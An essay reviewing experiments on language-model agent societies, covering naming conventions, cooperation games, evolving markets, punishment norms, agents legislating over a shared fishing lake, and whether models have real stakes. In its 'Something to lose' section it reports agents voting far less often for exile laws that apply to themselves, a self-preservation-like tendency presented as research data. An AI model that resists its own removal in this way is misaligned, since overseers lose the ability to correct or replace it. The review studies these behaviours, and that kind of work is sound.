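In small populations, either word could win through early luck. As populations grew, the stronger word won more often, and above a threshold size it won every time the population reached agreement. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations of increasing size chose the stronger word in 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of runs. The threshold was two agents for "short" and "tall" with Llama 3.1, but about 10,000 for another pair with Qwen QwQ-32B.

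A simplified calculation shows why group size has this effect. If each agent independently chose M with a probability of 56.3 per cent, the Llama agents' average by their third meeting, M would have a majority in about 74 per cent of groups of 25 and 99 per cent of groups of 301. Real agents influence each other, which can strengthen the majority.

Populations sometimes settled on a word that individual agents did not prefer. With one pair of words, single Llama agents leaned towards one while populations of six or more favoured the other. Populations of Qwen and of Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her" over "his", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama did the reverse, although single agents of all four models behaved almost identically. Nobody could have predicted these results from an agent's first choice, so interaction between agents clearly affects which word wins.

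But above the threshold the convention fails the many-runs test for a norm, as Anagnou and Salge point out. In some cases the weaker word would also be stable if a population reached it, but populations that start without memories never do. The convention is then emergent in that agents must interact to produce it, but also inherited in that the model's training has already determined which word will win.

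### Generosity and revenge

Choosing a letter in the naming game requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't show whether language-model agents will make sacrifices for each other. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests this with a version of the donation game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. A donor can give away any amount, and the recipient gets double. No agent meets the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible. But donors see what the recipient last gave, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

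Each agent first writes itself a one-sentence strategy. After twelve rounds the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, donations rose in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in populations of GPT-4o, and rose and then often crashed in populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Cooperation among Claude agents took off in three of the five runs, where first-generation agents had given away 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their units on average. It failed in the two that began at 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, although five runs are too few to establish one. When agents could also spend some of their own units to take units from a recipient, Claude agents did so in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up somewhat richer on average. Gemini agents did so in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer.

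Cooperation grew among the Claude agents even though they wrote their own rules, whereas in older simulations of indirect reciprocity it collapsed once individuals could have their own judging rules. But all twelve agents ran on the same model, so they probably shared a sense of what counts as generous before the first round. The experimenters may therefore have supplied a judging rule without writing one in, which would make the result less encouraging for indirect reciprocity than it first appears.

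Vallinder and Hughes also mention that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude makes each strategy it rewrites a little more generous, donations could rise even if generous agents had no advantage.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this problem. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its own prompt, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one, whose prompt the model had rewritten from a successful agent's prompt. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market paid them. Every answer earned 100 units. In one market, wrong answers were fined 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In another,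 mistakes carried no penalty, but agents were charged 1 unit for every token (roughly a short word) they wrote. In a third condition, the program replaced two agents at random each round, so success made no difference.

| Condition | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
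| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less survived longer, and they also made more mistakes. The last row, which shows the condition without selection, matters most for the question of inheritance. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, apparently because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With ten runs this rise was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise under fines. Without this condition, researchers could easily attribute the entire rise under fines to the market.

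*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts Axelrod's metanorms to language models. Seven GPT-4 agents took a test on which they could cheat, then discussed the scores and could punish each other. The prompt set each agent's character, for example "Vengefulness: 5 out of 7". In two of ten discussions among very bold and vengeful agents, almost everybody cheated, and the others punished agents who had punished cheating, judging that they were disrupting order.

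Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm. It is close to the opposite of Axelrod's, which punishes people for not punishing offenders. The experiment improves on his program in one respect, because his agents could not punish someone for punishing a defector. But vengefulness is an assumption in both, and GPT-4 also brings in what it learned in training about how vengeful people talk.

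### Agents who write their own laws

In later experiments, agents make rules as well as follow them. *Emergence World* (2026) simulates a town where agents talk, work, vote and pass laws for weeks of simulated time. The designers supply much of the society in advance, including a currency and a five-article constitution, which the agents can amend if 70 per cent of them agree.

In the first season, nothing enforced the rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that a town of ten Grok agents lost all ten within four days. A GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten, with little violence, while a Gemini town kept all ten and a town with a mixture of models kept three. The agents' training is an obvious explanation for the difference, but the paper reports only one town for each model, so chance may explain part of it.

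*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is a more controlled test, with 40 runs per condition across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents share a lake for twelve rounds, and each needs seven fish a round. The fish they leave in the lake double in number, up to a maximum. After fishing, the agents discuss what to do and write laws as short computer programs. The simulator tests each law and shows the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority votes for the law, it runs automatically in every later round.

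With a maximum of 100 fish, the lake can supply 50 a round and the agents need 35. Communities lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving in 21 of 40 runs without laws and in 30 with them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the difference is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six comparisons.

In the harshest version the maximum falls to 56, so the lake can feed only four. Laws then saved one community in 40. The agents often proposed to exile somebody, but passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named a victim. Wording and timing had a large effect. In a separate test with one fixed law, 8 per cent of votes favoured it when the preview named the person it would remove at once, and 55 per cent did when the removal came later. When the community began with 100 fish in a treasury, it survived in 11 of 40 runs, usually without exiling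 anybody. (The shortage is seven fish a round, so 100 fish would cover it for 14 rounds.)

These agents have much more freedom than the agents in Powers and colleagues' model, who could only decide what share of their product to spend on punishment. But they can't change the voting procedure or refuse to obey a law, because the simulator carries out the laws. And the laws they propose most often, catch limits and welfare payments, are familiar from human legislation. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) treats the laws that models write as evidence of the legal notions they absorbed in training, and cites research suggesting that what seems new in a model's writing is mostly recombination. The laws' contents are therefore poor evidence of emergence, and the votes and the community's survival are better evidence because they depend on what happens during the run.

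Knowing about an institution doesn't guarantee that agents will use it. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B play three games, one of them about contributing to a common pool. The agents started without rules and could vote on proposals every ten turns. In the common-pool game, players could pay one token to take three from another player. Paying to punish free-riders is a well-known remedy in experimental economics, but in 30 runs across the three games, no agent proposed a rule that members should do it. Some of their rules set penalties, such as 5 per cent for contributing too little, but made nobody responsible for collecting them. An automated search for good rules, run from outside the group, did find costly punishment.

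Niranjani and colleagues think a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. Training that makes models agreeable could also make them reluctant to punish. Under either explanation, the result is evidence against the simplest version of the training-data objection, which holds that agents reproduce published findings about the game they are playing.

### Emulated regularities

Anagnou and Salge are more precise about what agents might inherit. They discuss an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues asked a language model a question it could answer correctly, but also showed it the same wrong answer from several supposed participants. The model often switched to the wrong answer, much as people did in the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s.

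Asch's participants were among people who might have thought less of them, whereas the model was given only lines of text that could not react to it. Anagnou and Salge therefore call its conformity an emulated regularity. People once maintained the pattern by rewarding agreement and punishing dissent, and the model reproduces it without belonging to any group that does so. A norm that a person has internalised is different because that person grew up in a community that enforced it and could enforce it again.

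They also describe emulated stakes, in which a model acts as though something mattered to it because the people in its training data acted that way. In work by Bito and colleagues, models voted at a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models conformed more when they had social reasons to, such as a ballot that carried their names or peers they would keep working with. Other agents can influence an agent that responds to such things, so a real norm could develop from an emulated stake.

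In the naming game, by contrast, the stake came from the experimenters, who told the agents to maximise their points. Anagnou and Salge accept the resulting convention as a norm by their definition, at least in small populations. But they object that we learn little about what agents would do if nobody had told them what to maximise, as when a company asks a purchasing agent to "get a good deal" without attaching a score.

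### Something to lose

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) doubt that today's language models have anything at stake. They start from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with enough computing power keep beating programs that rely on hand-coded expertise. In Sutton's examples, they point out, both methods attempt the same task. A chess program with hand-written advice and one that searches millions of positions are both built to win. Social simulation, by contrast, replaced agents built to act with models that had learned to predict text, and a model that predicts how two neighbours will quarrel over a ladder loses nothing if they do.

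Downes and colleagues argue that this matters little for studying conventions or the spread of an opinion, but a great deal for studying cooperation, punishment and bargaining, which exist only where someone could do better by acting against the group. They call Schelling's simulated households crude but "interested", and language-model agents sophisticated but "disinterested".

Schelling's simulated households don't care where they live either. They count as interested because the program makes them move when too few neighbours resemble them, so having a stake must mean that outcomes reliably change what an agent does. By that standard, language-model agents sometimes have stakes. In Rehm's lake simulation, one Qwen model voted for its own exile laws 85 per cent of the time when they applied to another agent and 3 per cent when they applied to itself. But adding a single sentence could raise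 agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Stakes that change this easily are a weak basis for a theory of how self-interested people came to cooperate.

Downes and colleagues tested their idea on 540 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew supplies from a shared store over eight periods. In one condition, the supplies had no lasting effect. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, used 20 every period and dropped out if the reserve ran out. To last all eight periods, an agent had to draw an average of (8 × 20 − 50)/8, or 13.75, units per period.

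Afterwards, the surviving agents stated how much they would take for each amount that others might take. Llama agents said they would take 12 units less, and Nova agents 9 less, when there was a reserve to protect and others took little. Both moved close to the amount they needed to survive, while Claude's answers did not change. No agent in any condition was a free-rider, meaning one that takes the maximum whatever others do, whereas about 30 per cent of people free-ride in comparable experiments.

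Downes and colleagues admit that their simulation contained no dilemma. Agents received whatever they asked for, even when the store was empty, and the store always refilled to at least 30 units. An agent that took too much could not hurt the others, so there was nothing to free-ride on. The absence of free-riding is therefore not evidence that the models lack interests. The reserve condition also added new arithmetic and a running balance, and the agents may simply have calculated the number they needed.

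Still, between 22 and 32 per cent of the agents with reserves went bankrupt, including 13 of Claude's 60, which drew 13.4 units on average. They held back to spare a store that could not run out. Downes and colleagues see agents acting out the story of a shared resource instead of responding to the real payoffs. That description seems right, but the agents had learned about the store from the story, and people who believed it might have held back too.

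The proposed remedy is to train agents on the consequences of their own actions, in games where interests partly conflict. Downes and colleagues would compare ordinary language models, the same models with lasting consequences during a game, and agents trained on such consequences. They predict that only the last group will contain cooperators, free-riders and punishers in roughly human proportions. The experiment would be worth doing, although such a mix may emerge without individual learning. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents learned nothing and could not anticipate bankruptcy, but the market still changed the makeup of the population by removing those that went bankrupt. In many older models of reciprocity, the population also changes through selection, without individual learning.

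### Telling emergence from inheritance

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that cannot have been in any model's training data. Changing the labels of an existing game is not enough, since a model can recognise a familiar structure under new names. Flint Ashery and colleagues used random six-character strings as names, and a collective preference still developed. That rules out a bias toward particular letters as the explanation, but not prior exposure to the game. A new game would have no human results for comparison, so researchers would have to run it with people as well.

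It may be easier to change a familiar game so that the usual answer is wrong. Niranjani and colleagues lowered the return on contributions to the common pool until contributing destroyed value. The deliberating agents adjusted their rules and did better than groups without rules, so they weren't just repeating that cooperation is good. These agents could see the new return. The agents in Downes and colleagues' pilot had a description that didn't match the real payoffs, and they followed the description. A useful experiment would test whether agents change their behaviour when they can discover such a mismatch from their own results.

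Researchers can also compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with a version trained further to be helpful. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a base version of Llama 3.1 developed a collective preference even sooner, by the second meeting. Zhu and colleagues found that the further training reduced conformity, sharply in some models. Downes and colleagues cite a study of Llama 3 in which the base model tended more strongly to cooperate than the tuned model. These comparisons show which stage of training a tendency comes from, but they can't show that it emerged from interaction, because both versions have learned from human text.

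Removal tests address that question more directly. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one earlier donation instead of three, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and stopped growing among Gemini agents, so information about others accounted for some of the growth. Pilgrim and colleagues removed selection by using random replacement. But such tests cannot remove what a model learned before the simulation began.

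That requires agents that have never learned from human text. The agents that learned to barter apples and bananas started from random behaviour, as did the pricing algorithms that learned to punish price cuts. If such agents develop a norm, they cannot have learned it from human writing. But they also achieve much less. The bartering agents, for example, never learned to give without a guaranteed swap. A compromise would be to train a language model on text with every mention of the institution under study removed. That might work for something as specific as bills of exchange, but it would not work for property, which people take for granted whenever they write about keys, thieves or birthday presents.

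Before simulating the tool-lending village, a modeller could prompt the language model for a time limit on returning a borrowed ladder. If the output is three days and every simulated village then settles on three days, the limit probably came from the training data. If villages running on the same model settle on different limits, and those limits pass the maintenance test, the households' dealings produced them. The idea that borrowers should return ladders at all would still have come from the training data.
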